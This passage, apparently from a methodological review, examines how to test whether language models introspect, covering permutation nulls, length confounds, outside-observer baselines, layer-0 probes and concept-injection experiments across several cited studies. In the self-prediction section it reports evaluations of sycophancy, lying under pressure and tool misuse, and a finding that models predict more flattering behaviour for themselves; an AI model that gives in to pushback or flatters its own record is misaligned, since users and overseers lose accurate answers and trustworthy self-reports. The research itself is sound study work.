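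Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a null of maxima in a search over far more candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 32,000 features for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. They gave the model 20 open-ended prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones about recipes and car repairs, and collected 100 replies to each prompt. They kept the 1,633 replies to the open-ended prompts that used words such as "consciousness" or "existence", and compared each feature's average activation in these with its average in 1,994 replies to the practical prompts.

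The largest difference was 31.55. The replies were then reassigned to groups at random 200 times. The largest difference from each reassignment averaged 1.43, with 95% between 0.60 and 3.34, and none came near 31.55, so p is 1 ÷ 201. The same threshold applies to every feature. The top-ranked feature, which was not the one with the largest difference, had a difference of 11.87, also well above the threshold.

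The comparison used raw differences because dividing each difference by the spread across features made the maximum larger under random labels than under the real ones. Random labels leave hardly any spread, so dividing by it inflates the differences.

But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled single replies, and 100 replies to the same prompt are no more independent than ten turns of the same conversation. All the replies to a prompt also belong to the same category, so the labels are almost perfectly clustered. If half of a feature's variance lies between prompts, the inflation factor is about 50 and the null should be about seven times as wide, with an average near 10 and an upper end near 24. If a feature responded identically to every reply to a prompt, the upper end would be about 33, slightly above the observed 31.55. These figures are rough, and text about consciousness very likely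 does activate different features from text about soup. But the observed value, though 22 times the null average, is probably much less extreme than that ratio suggests.

Elsewhere in the paper, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do allow for this. They measured how often replies contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI", using eight prompts with 12 replies each. The rate was 87.5%, with a confidence interval from 79.4% to 92.7% if the replies are independent. Resampling whole prompts gave a wider interval, from 77.1% to 96.9%.

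### Counting "loop" in 50 runs

Dadfar's February 2026 study of the words models use to describe their own processing has most of these problems. Dadfar asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to examine itself, starting from the question "What are you?", and to write a long series of numbered observations in a single reply. Under such prompts, models use words such as "loop", "surge", "shimmer" and "pulse", and sometimes invent new ones. Dadfar wanted to know whether the use of these words correlates with the model's activations.

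Dadfar measured the verbal report by counting words. For "loop", the count was the total number of times "loop", "recursive", "circular", "iteration" and "cyclical" appeared in a run. The internal measures were six statistics of the activations at one early layer, such as their greatest norm and their lag-1 autocorrelation, which is high when the activations at successive tokens are similar. Dadfar chose the layer where adding a direction increased introspective vocabulary the most. The choice did not favour the correlations because it did not depend on them.

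Across 50 runs, the count of "loop" words correlated with autocorrelation at r = 0.44 (Pearson, p = 0.002). Each run contributes one pair of values, so clustering within runs is not an issue. The correlation was 0.38 without outliers, and Spearman's rho was 0.36. Dadfar used standard significance tests for single correlations and did not compare the correlation with a null distribution of maxima.

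To check whether the word alone explained the result, Dadfar had the model write 25 texts about things that actually loop, such as roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These texts contained about nine times as many "loop" words each as the introspective runs, but the correlation between the word count and autocorrelation was 0.05. For "surge", the correlation with the greatest norm was 0.44 in the introspective runs and 0.60 in descriptions of things such as ocean waves and financial markets, so Dadfar concluded that this link was not specific to introspection.

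Dadfar repeated the study with Qwen 2.5 32B and found larger correlations for other words. The count of "mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with low-frequency spectral power, which measures slow fluctuations in the activations. In descriptive texts, the correlation was −0.09.

The study also reports failures. In Llama, "pulse" correlated with low-frequency power at r = 0.29 (p = 0.038), but p rose to 0.052 after Dadfar divided the power by the number of tokens. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few runs with very high counts, was not significant. In Qwen, "resonance" correlated with mid-frequency power at 0.45 (p = 0.001), but the same adjustment reduced the correlation to −0.04. The original correlation was about as large as the main result for "loop", but it was entirely due to differences in length.

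### Run length

Dadfar used total counts, not rates, and argues against adjusting for length because a model that examines itself more deeply writes more and so uses more introspective words. That may be true, but if "loop" words and autocorrelation both simply rise with length, their correlation doesn't show that the word tracks anything about the activations beyond how long the model wrote. A run that gets stuck repeating itself about recursive loops will also have many "loop" words and similar activations from token to token, whether or not the model has registered anything about its own state. Dadfar excluded nine steered runs from another analysis because repetition by itself inflates word counts.

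Ten control words, such as "the", "and" and "question", show how much length matters. Of the 50 correlations between these words and five of the activation measures, 16 were significant, where chance would give 2.5. Most involved spectral power, which correlated with "the" at 0.65. The control word that correlated most with autocorrelation was "pull", at 0.40. Dadfar calls each numbered observation a "pull", so the word's count probably reflects how many observations the model wrote. The gap between 0.40 and 0.44 is negligible with 50 runs.

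Partial correlation estimates what remains of a relation once a third variable is held constant. Suppose the counts of "loop" and "pull" correlate at 0.6, an invented figure. Holding "pull" constant would then reduce the 0.44 to:

(0.44 − 0.6 × 0.40) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.27

With 50 runs, this correlation falls just inside the null band of ±0.28. However, the other nine control words all correlated with autocorrelation at less than 0.32, so length alone probably can't explain the full 0.44. The evidence for Qwen is stronger, because "mirror" still correlated with spectral power at 0.60 after division by the number of tokens, while no control word reached 0.13.

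Dadfar's main reply to the length objection is the descriptive control, where the texts were longer and the correlation vanished. But a correlation depends on how much length varies between texts, not on how long they are on average. If the descriptive texts were all similarly long, length could not produce a correlation among them, even if it produced one in the introspective runs.

The control also has only 25 texts, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from −0.35 to 0.44 and barely excludes a correlation as large as the original. If the true correlation in descriptive texts were 0.44, a control of this size would miss it about 40% of the time. To claim that the link is specific to introspection, a researcher has to test the difference between the two correlations. Fisher's transformation turns 0.44 into 0.472 and 0.05 into 0.050, and the standard error of the difference is √(1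 ÷ 47 + 1 ÷ 22) = 0.258. The difference is 1.63 standard errors, which gives p = 0.10. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for "mirror" in Qwen, where the same calculation gives 3.2 standard errors and p = 0.002.

Even these figures assume 25 independent texts, but Dadfar used five subjects with five texts each. For "surge", descriptions of electrical surges had higher peaks in the norm than descriptions of crowds, so part of the 0.60 reflects differences between subjects. If nearly all of it reflects those differences, the control has closer to five independent cases than 25.

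### Choosing the words and the measures

Five word families and six measures give 30 possible pairs in Llama alone. If the pairs were independent, the largest of 30 chance correlations over 50 runs would exceed about 0.43 in 5% of studies. The observed correlation of 0.44 is close to that threshold, and the rank correlation of 0.36 is well below it. If Dadfar chose in advance to pair "loop" with autocorrelation, the ordinary band of ±0.28 applies, and both values lie outside it.

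Dadfar did not preregister the pairs but says that they followed from the meanings of the words. This is convincing for "loop" and autocorrelation, but less so for "mirror" and slow fluctuations. Dadfar also gives inconsistent accounts of where the word families came from. In one place, Dadfar writes that they came from earlier work on other models, before anyone had collected activations, and in another that they came from terms that emerged in Llama's and Qwen's own runs. Choosing words from the same runs need not bias the correlations if nobody had yet looked at the activations, but readers can't check the order of events.

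Dadfar corrected for multiple testing by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to nine tests, all of which passed. The nine leave out "pulse" and the failed "resonance" pair, but including them would not have changed the outcome, because nine p-values of 0.005 or less would all pass even among 90 tests. This robustness depends partly on which tests are grouped with "loop". Three of the nine concern "surge", which Dadfar regards as unrelated to introspection, and three come from another model. The small p-values of these tests relax the limit for the rest.

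The size of the correlation is less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from 0.18 to 0.64. Published correlations also tend to be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published and, with 50 runs, only a correlation beyond about 0.28 is significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would find a significant correlation 28% of the time, and those significant correlations would average about 0.36. A replication would need about 38 runs for 80% power if the true correlation is 0.44, but about 194 if it is 0.2.

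*Replication Data* (2026), a dataset with code released a month after Dadfar's study, comes from a failed attempt to replicate it. According to the dataset's description, the link between words and activations did not hold after correcting for length or when tested across models. The vocabulary still narrowed and the activations still settled into repeating cycles, but *Replication Data* attributes both to long generation in general, not to self-examination. This is one unconfirmed attempt, and it contradicts the evidence for Qwen more sharply than the evidence for Llama, where length was already a serious concern. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, the correlation for "loop" is weak evidence that models' words track their processing.

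Dadfar suggests a better test, checking within each run whether autocorrelation is higher in passages where "loop" appears. This would remove the effect of differences in total length between runs, but it would introduce shared drift as a confound. If the vocabulary narrows and the activations become more repetitive towards the end of every run, "loop" words and autocorrelation will rise together even if they have no other connection. Shuffling passages freely would remove this drift from the null, making the correlation look like introspection. A fairer null would pair the word counts from one run with the activations from another at the same positions in the text.

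## Correlations that need no access to internal states

A correlation outside the permutation band is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rating and the probe score may both depend on the content of the conversation, as in the example of the user whose dog has died. To test for introspection, researchers have to compare the model's report with predictions made without access to its internal states.

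### A shared cause

Suppose the rating and the probe score each correlate 0.7 with how pleasant the conversation is and share nothing else. If we standardise all three, then:

rating = 0.7 × pleasantness + noise

probe score = 0.7 × pleasantness + unrelated noise

If the rating and the score each correlate at 0.7 with some feature of the user's messages, and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With 40 independent conversations, the null band ends at 0.31. About nine studies in ten would therefore find a significant correlation, even though the model could have produced every rating by reading the user's messages.

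Holding pleasantness constant gives a partial correlation of:

(0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0

Rank correlations give almost the same result. If the variables are normally distributed, Spearman's rho is 0.47 between rating and score and 0.68 between each of them and pleasantness, so the partial correlation between rating and score, controlling for pleasantness, is 0.01.

Suppose instead that the model does use its state. Pleasantness correlates 0.7 with the state, which the probe measures perfectly, and the rating depends only on the state, with which it also correlates 0.7. The rating then correlates 0.49 with pleasantness, and the partial correlation between rating and probe score, controlling for pleasantness, is 0.57. In this idealised case, the partial correlation clearly separates the two models.

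Real data are less clear because nobody can measure pleasantness exactly. If the researcher's measure of it has a reliability of 0.6, the model that only reads the messages gets a partial correlation of 0.28 instead of 0. With 400 independent conversations, that is far outside the band. The model that uses its state can also get a low partial correlation. If the state correlates with pleasantness at 0.95 instead of 0.7, it varies little once pleasantness is held constant, and the partial correlation is only 0.29. The two models are then almost impossible to tell apart. More raters would make the measure of pleasantness more reliable, but the researcher also needs equally pleasant conversations in which the state differs.

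### Predictions to compare with the report

Four baselines estimate, in different ways, how well the internal measure could be predicted without the model's report. A researcher can use them instead of listing everything in a conversation that might affect both the report and the internal measure.

| Baseline | What it can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Observer of the text | The whole transcript | The model's activations |
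| Another model's prediction | The same question and similar training | The first model's weights and activations |
| Generic report | The same model and the same information | A question about the model itself |
| Probe on the input layer | The words of the input | Anything the later layers compute |

Nisbett and Wilson's rule for people can be tested on language models by comparing a model's self-reports with the guesses of an observer that sees only the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how Song, Lederman and colleagues did this for reports of sampling temperature, which Gemini had seemed to guess correctly. When they asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and when they asked for a factual one, it generally reported a low temperature. The reports followed the style of the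 text, and a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

For the generic report, the researcher asks the model under study how a capable AI assistant would behave, rather than how "you" would. If the answers to both questions predict the model's behaviour equally well, asking the model about itself has not improved the prediction. But the model might answer the general question by working out what it would do itself, so this baseline is best combined with another model's answers.

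No baseline can completely rule out the text as the explanation for a correlation. A model's weights and the text it has processed determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences, so an observer with both could calculate the probe score. Privileged access therefore has to mean an advantage over observers with limited resources. Song, Lederman and colleagues require the model to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A weak observer makes this test too easy. If the observer misses irony that the model understands, the model's report will track the probe score more closely than the observer's prediction does, but only because the model understands the text better.

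### Can a model report its own activations?

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested reports of activations without using any words for feelings. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people see a live signal from their own brain and learn to change it. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence describing a moral or immoral act, and average the residual stream at one layer over the sentence's tokens.
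2. Project the average onto a chosen direction and convert the result to a label, 0 or 1.
3. Show the model many sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels mean.
4. Give it a new sentence and ask for the label.

Some directions came from logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, in decreasing order of variance. Most principal components had little to do with morality.

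In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the morality direction, and higher for the first principal components than for later ones. The model did significantly worse than an ideal observer, whose performance is the theoretical upper limit. Li and colleagues concluded that models can report their activations, but only along a small number of directions. They measured accuracy and cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the right label a low probability) rather than a rank correlation against a null band.

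The obvious alternative explanation is that the model learned to classify the sentences. Suppose a sentence about telling a crying baby that one loves her is labeled 1, and a sentence about telling her that one hates her is labeled 0. After enough examples like these, any good reader would guess that 1 means acceptable, and could predict the labels without seeing the activations they came from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples, but say its advantage is that it specifies exactly which activations the model has to report.

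Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this alternative on the 8B model and its 70B counterpart. For the morality direction, they randomly permuted the moral and immoral labels before fitting the logistic regression. The resulting direction still exists in the model's activations, and projecting a new sentence onto it still produces a label, but the labels no longer correspond to morality. Accuracy fell from well above chance with the original direction to close to what the model would have scored by always giving the more common label.

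This is good evidence that morality explained the original success, but weaker evidence that the model can't read its activations. Permuting the labels removes the easy rule and leaves one that is harder to learn. Even a model with perfect access to its activations would have to work out, from a few hundred examples, which of thousands of possible directions the labels follow. The fair comparison is a classifier fitted to the real activations with the same examples. If that classifier also failed, the model's failure would be little evidence about access. The sentence and the weights together determine the new label, so Singh and colleagues' argument that the sentences carry almost no information about the new labels can't be literally true.

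The first fit also used only 900 sentences, fewer than the number of entries in an activation vector, so logistic regression could separate even random labels perfectly. A repeat of the test, suggested by a reviewer, used enough sentences to avoid this problem and a Qwen model that accepts longer inputs. The pattern was the same.

The test for the principal components used a linear probe on layer 0, the vectors that represent the input tokens before any layer has processed them. The probe predicted each sentence's label from the average of its vectors, which discards word order. With 100 to 400 training sentences, it usually matched or beat the model's own answers for the first principal component, and the results for other components were similar. The words therefore already contained the information needed for the task. This doesn't prove that the model used the words, but none of the results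 requires access to later layers to explain it.

### Which belief is dominant?

Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). That study gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as that someone who worked in Paris had worked in London. Its internal measure, "belief dominance", was how often each answer could be decoded from the model's activations across layers and generated tokens. The model had to predict which of three clusters its belief dominance fell into.

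Singh and colleagues trained layer-0 probes on the names alone, without the sentence that created the conflict. The table gives accuracy.

| Method | Llama, learned answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, learned answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest cluster | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
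| Probe on both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

At least one probe beat the model in every column. The table shows that names alone predict the clusters at least as well as the model did, perhaps because models have learned more about famous people and places. It doesn't show that the model used its information badly, because the probes had 450 training cases and the model had only 30 examples. The first row is also a harsh comparison, because the model's examples were split equally among the clusters and didn't indicate which was most common in the test set. With a balanced test set, the model did better than the one in three expected by chance, but still no better than the probes overall.

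Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations and found that the predictions shifted, which they took as evidence against pattern matching. Singh and colleagues reply that the change may have shifted the predictions by altering how the model processed the names, without the model monitoring its beliefs.

They conclude that current evidence is insufficient to show that language models monitor their own states, but they don't claim that models are unable to. Their probes show that these results don't require privileged access, though they accept that a better version of the task might. They also argue that privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second process that represents the first. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review uses its activations too, but nobody calls that introspection. This stricter requirement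 is reasonable for a theory of introspection, but a developer who only wants to know whether happiness ratings carry information about the model's state just needs to show that the ratings predict the state better than a reader of the conversation could.

Aoki and colleagues made a related change to the other half of Li and colleagues' study, which had asked models to control their activations. In the new version, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, without being told that the score came from a probe on its activations. Because the sentence was fixed, the model couldn't raise the score by writing something more positive. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

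This experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, which may be harder than reporting them, so its failure doesn't settle whether models can report. It also produced an example of shared drift. For sentences of neutral sentiment, at the middle layer, the probe's readings and the share of "positive" answers both rose over the turns, even when the scores were random. Correlating the two across turns would have made the answers appear to track the activations.

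### Predicting one's own behaviour

The same baselines have been more revealing for statements about behaviour, where researchers can compare many models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions of how often they would do certain things with the models' actual behaviour. This tests knowledge of behaviour, not of activations. The study covers 12 model configurations from six laboratories and nine evaluations, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools.

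In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. They calculated Pearson's r between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. The averages below cover all models and evaluations with enough reliable variation. The researchers estimated uncertainty with bootstrap intervals, not null bands, and using Spearman's rho did not change the conclusions.

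| Prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

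The 0.04 is partly due to how the study handled constant answers. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, which made the correlation undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar counted it as zero. A model that always predicts no bad behaviour therefore scores the same as one that guesses at random, although the causes may differ. Self-prediction was much better with the exact questions, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well. The general question did better by 0.03, with an interval from 0.03 worse to 0.10 better.

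The 0.35 correlation for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because averaging many models' answers cancels their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, between each model's answers and the behaviour of one model at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Such a small difference suggests that the models have little self-knowledge.

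Self-knowledge can only be tested where models behave differently, so they estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model. The share was only about 4% for ability at different exam subjects, but 97% in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. In both versions of the policy tests, models predicted better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, by about 0.2. But the average of other models' answers was as good or better, so even here the advantage isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge.

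The study also reports partial correlations between a model's self-predictions and its behaviour, holding the other models' average behaviour constant. The correlation was 0.04 for self-predictions from a description, with an interval that included zero, and 0.12 for self-predictions with the exact questions, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. The second result is some evidence that self-predictions contain information beyond shared behaviour, but that information isn't necessarily self-knowledge. It may come from details of the test questions that the other models' average doesn't capture.

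Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behavior. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why these results might not apply to reports of a current state. The rate at which a model gives in to pushback is a property of its weights across many conversations and is not present in any single run. A happiness rating, however, refers to something that may be present in the activations while the model answers. A model could therefore lack information about its long-run habits and still report its current state.

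### Confidence about a particular question

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model's own performance. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks, covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer. In the main comparison, they calculated Kendall's tau-b between two models' difference in confidence and their difference in performance across questions.

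The covariance shows why differences are useful. Write c for confidence, p for performance, and A and B for the two models:

Cov(cA − cB, pA − pB) = Cov(cA, pA) + Cov(cB, pB) − Cov(cA, pB) − Cov(cB, pA)

The positive terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own performance, and the negative terms measure how well it predicts the other model's performance. If both models' confidence reflects only how hard each question is in general, the terms cancel. The same reasoning applies to tau-b, although it is not a covariance.

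The average tau-b was 0.037 on SQuAD (factual questions), 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. Moran and Whiting compared these values with two null distributions. The first shuffled every column separately, and the observed values were slightly but significantly above it. The second kept each model's confidence paired with its own performance but shuffled the questions separately for each model. This removes the negative terms, so it shows how large tau-b would be if the models' confidence had nothing in common. Except on MathBench, the observed average was well below this null, so most of the useful information in a model's confidence was shared with other models.

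Even the small remainder might not reflect self-knowledge. If model A always says no and always fails, its columns are constant and only Cov(cB, pB) is left. B's general ability to judge difficulty can then be mistaken for knowledge of how it differs from A. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the comparison with models of similar accuracy, and the association disappeared everywhere except on MathBench.

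On MathBench, the association was concentrated in pairs of one model trained to reason step by step and one that wasn't, where the median tau-b was 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, which made their confidence informative. Users may find that confidence useful, but it isn't knowledge of an ability the model hasn't yet used.

They also compared a model's confidence in repeated samples with the average confidence of all the models. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's own confidence predicted its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.731, against 0.751 for the average. For Claude 3 Haiku, the values were 0.622 and 0.750. The average did better in six of seven comparisons and nearly tied in the other. Averaging over models gives this baseline an advantage, as it did with the predictions of behaviour, so the pairwise result is stronger evidence.

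They also found that, across SQuAD questions, a summary of the models' shared confidence had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with a summary of their shared performance, but only 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all models agreed. This drop is easy to overinterpret, because removing those questions also narrows the range. Halving the spread of one variable would by itself lower a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.34.

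### The case for privileged access

The best-known positive evidence comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character. They then trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions about the first model. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

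Both models learned from examples of the same behaviour, so the first model's advantage can't come from having seen facts about itself that the second hadn't. But the comparison doesn't control for every difference between the models. The first can work out its response and read off the second character of that response, while examples can't teach the second model every detail of how the first responds. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation would count as privileged access, but not as one process monitoring another. A model might also be able to simulate its next response but not report its current state.

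Singh and colleagues regard a study by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about, for example, the features of a flat. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights given to each feature. When asked in a fresh conversation, the models reported weights that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with those behind their choices. Before this training, the models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights. That baseline rules out common-sense guesses, and the fresh conversation prevents the models from inferring the weights from choices they can see. But the training may also have stored facts about the preferences that the models can recall without examining how they decide.

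Training a model to report a property of itself can change that property. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records. But their behaviour also changed, and some of the new predictions described the model as it had been before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

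In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Binder and colleagues. They tested 21 open models without training them to introspect, asking each about grammar and likely next words and comparing its answers with the probabilities it gave to the corresponding text. This is closer to the test of happiness ratings than the studies of behaviour are, because output probabilities are an internal measure. They found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of another model with almost the same knowledge.

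Using a near-twin controls for knowledge of language that the two models share, which an unrelated model would not. It also makes self-knowledge hard to detect, because the twins' internal measures are so similar. For example, if those measures correlate at 0.95, and one model's reports correlate at 0.5 with its own measure and are related to its twin's only through that measure, the reports' expected correlation with the twin's measure is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. Detecting a difference of 0.025 with 80% power takes about 950 independent cases. The partial correlation between the reports and the model's own measure, holding the twin's constant, is 0.18, and detecting it takes only about 250. A researcher could test happiness ratings the same way, by running identical conversations through two closely related models and checking whether each model's ratings correlate with its own probe scores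 when the other's are held constant.

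## Changing the state and checking the report

Comparisons with outside observers can make the text a less likely explanation for a model's report, but they can't rule it out. An intervention can, at least for the start of the answer. The researcher gives the model exactly the same text twice and alters its activations in one of the runs. Because the text is identical, if the first words of the report differ systematically between altered and unaltered runs, the alteration must have caused the difference. Once the answers diverge, the model may infer the rest of its report from what it has just written.

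### A concept-injection trial

Lindsey used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. A trial goes as follows:

1. Choose a word, such as "oceans". Give the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans" and record the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply.
2. Subtract the average of the same recording for many other words. The difference is the concept vector.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and does so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
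4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.
5. Count a success if the model claims to detect a thought, makes this claim before mentioning the concept, names the concept correctly and stays coherent.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether they succeeded. In 100 trials without an injection, which serve as the null, they never claimed to detect one.

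To compare with the correlations in earlier sections, suppose a model answers yes on 20% of injected trials and never on an equal number of unaltered ones. Spearman's rho between injection and answer is then 0.33, even though the model misses four out of five injections. If the 20% comes from 50 trials, one per concept, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. The estimate is probably also somewhat too high, because the layer and strength were chosen to give the best result.

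Only a narrow range of injection strengths was useful. Models usually didn't notice weak injections, while strong ones made the concept dominate the answer. For example, a model with "vegetables" injected wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but wrote about the concept anyway, adding in one case that the ocean remained calm. The explanation in step 3 also mattered. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept.

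### What to compare an injection with

An answer of "yes, I detect a thought" can have causes other than introspection, and each needs its own comparison.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sham run | Alters nothing and asks the same question | The model says yes whatever happens |
| Unrelated question | Injects "oceans" and asks whether the Earth is flat | Injection makes yes more likely for any question |
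| Concept not injected | Injects "masquerades" and asks about oceans | Any injection produces the same yes |
| Impact-matched perturbation | Adds a random direction that disrupts the output equally | The model notices only that something disturbed it |
| Text-only run | Shows the model its altered words without the injection | The model infers the change from its own words |

For a random perturbation, researchers commonly use a random vector of the same length as the concept vector. But activations usually vary little along a random direction, so the random vector tends to disturb the model less. If the model's reports depended only on the size of the disturbance, it would still detect concept vectors more often than random ones, and so would seem to recognise concepts. To make the disturbances comparable, the researcher adjusts the random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities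 as much as the concept vector does.

Lindsey used several of these comparisons. Injection did not raise the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. To test whether the model claimed a detection just so it could talk about the concept, he told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

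### How an injection can produce a "yes"

Counting yes answers to unrelated questions can miss a general effect of injection. Before a model answers, it gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. If "yes" and "no" have the same logit, they are equally likely, and if "yes" is 6 below "no", the model says yes about once in 400 times. Suppose an injection makes the model less certain and halves every such gap:

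| Question | Gap before | Gap after | Chance of yes before | Chance of yes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −6 | −3 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Do you detect a thought? | −2 | −1 | 12% | 27% |

The injection has the same effect on both questions, but the second gains 15 percentage points and the first gains fewer than 5. Someone who only counts answers could mistake the difference for introspection.

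*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay, therefore compares logits. It covers 14 open models from five families and injects 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question about as far towards yes as it moved answers to factual questions whose correct answer is no. The difference was 0.01 logits (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). But individual models had differences as large as +4.14 and −2.83, so an interval that treated the 14 models as the independent cases would extend at least 1 logit either side of the average. The average is therefore weak evidence about open models in general, and injection did move some models' answers further towards yes on the detection question than on the factual ones.

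The essay also reports results for questions whose normal answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injection moved these answers towards no, whereas a general preference for yes should have made them firmer. Across all the questions, large gaps between yes and no tended to shrink in both directions. This fits growing uncertainty better than a preference for yes, though a few models behaved differently.

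Shrinking gaps could explain the "yes" in a successful trial but not the correct name. The essay attributes the name to "concept leakage". The vector is still active after the model writes "the injected thought is about", so it makes "oceans" a likely next word whether or not the model has recognised anything. Lindsey's rule that the claim must come before the name doesn't exclude this sequence.

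The essay tested whether the models knew which concept was present by injecting one concept and asking about another. No model was significantly more inclined to say yes when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. This is evidence against the models recognizing the content, but a model could still have detected that something was wrong and said yes to whatever concept the question mentioned.

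### Detecting a change but not its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached that conclusion by repeating Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and scored detection and naming separately. At the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model ever named the right concept in more than 14%. Neither gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 unaltered trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

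The wrong names had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things. Correct names came later in the answer than wrong ones, as if the model started with a default guess that the injected vector sometimes changed.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls are harder to pass than a question about the shape of the Earth. They asked models whether another model had received an injected thought, and at many layers the models said yes as often as they did about themselves. At one of the better layers, under a strong injection, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either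 of these at the same layers, and Lederman and Mahowald take the excess as real detection. That seems reasonable, but the rate of yes answers to absurd questions is a better baseline than the 0% rate in unaltered trials, so the raw detection rates overstate the ability considerably.

They also stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections in the later layers, as concept leakage predicts. Mentions did not fall significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where detection held up best against the controls. Qwen can therefore sometimes name the concept after the injection has stopped. The injection's effects can persist in the activations stored for earlier tokens, and these may still make the word more likely without the model recognising it.

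Lederman and Mahowald's results still differ from the essay's on one point. They found that injection lowered the probability of yes relative to no on plain questions whose answer is no, whereas the essay reports that injection generally raised it. The two studies share one model, Qwen3-235B, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation.

### Eight models and a constant answer

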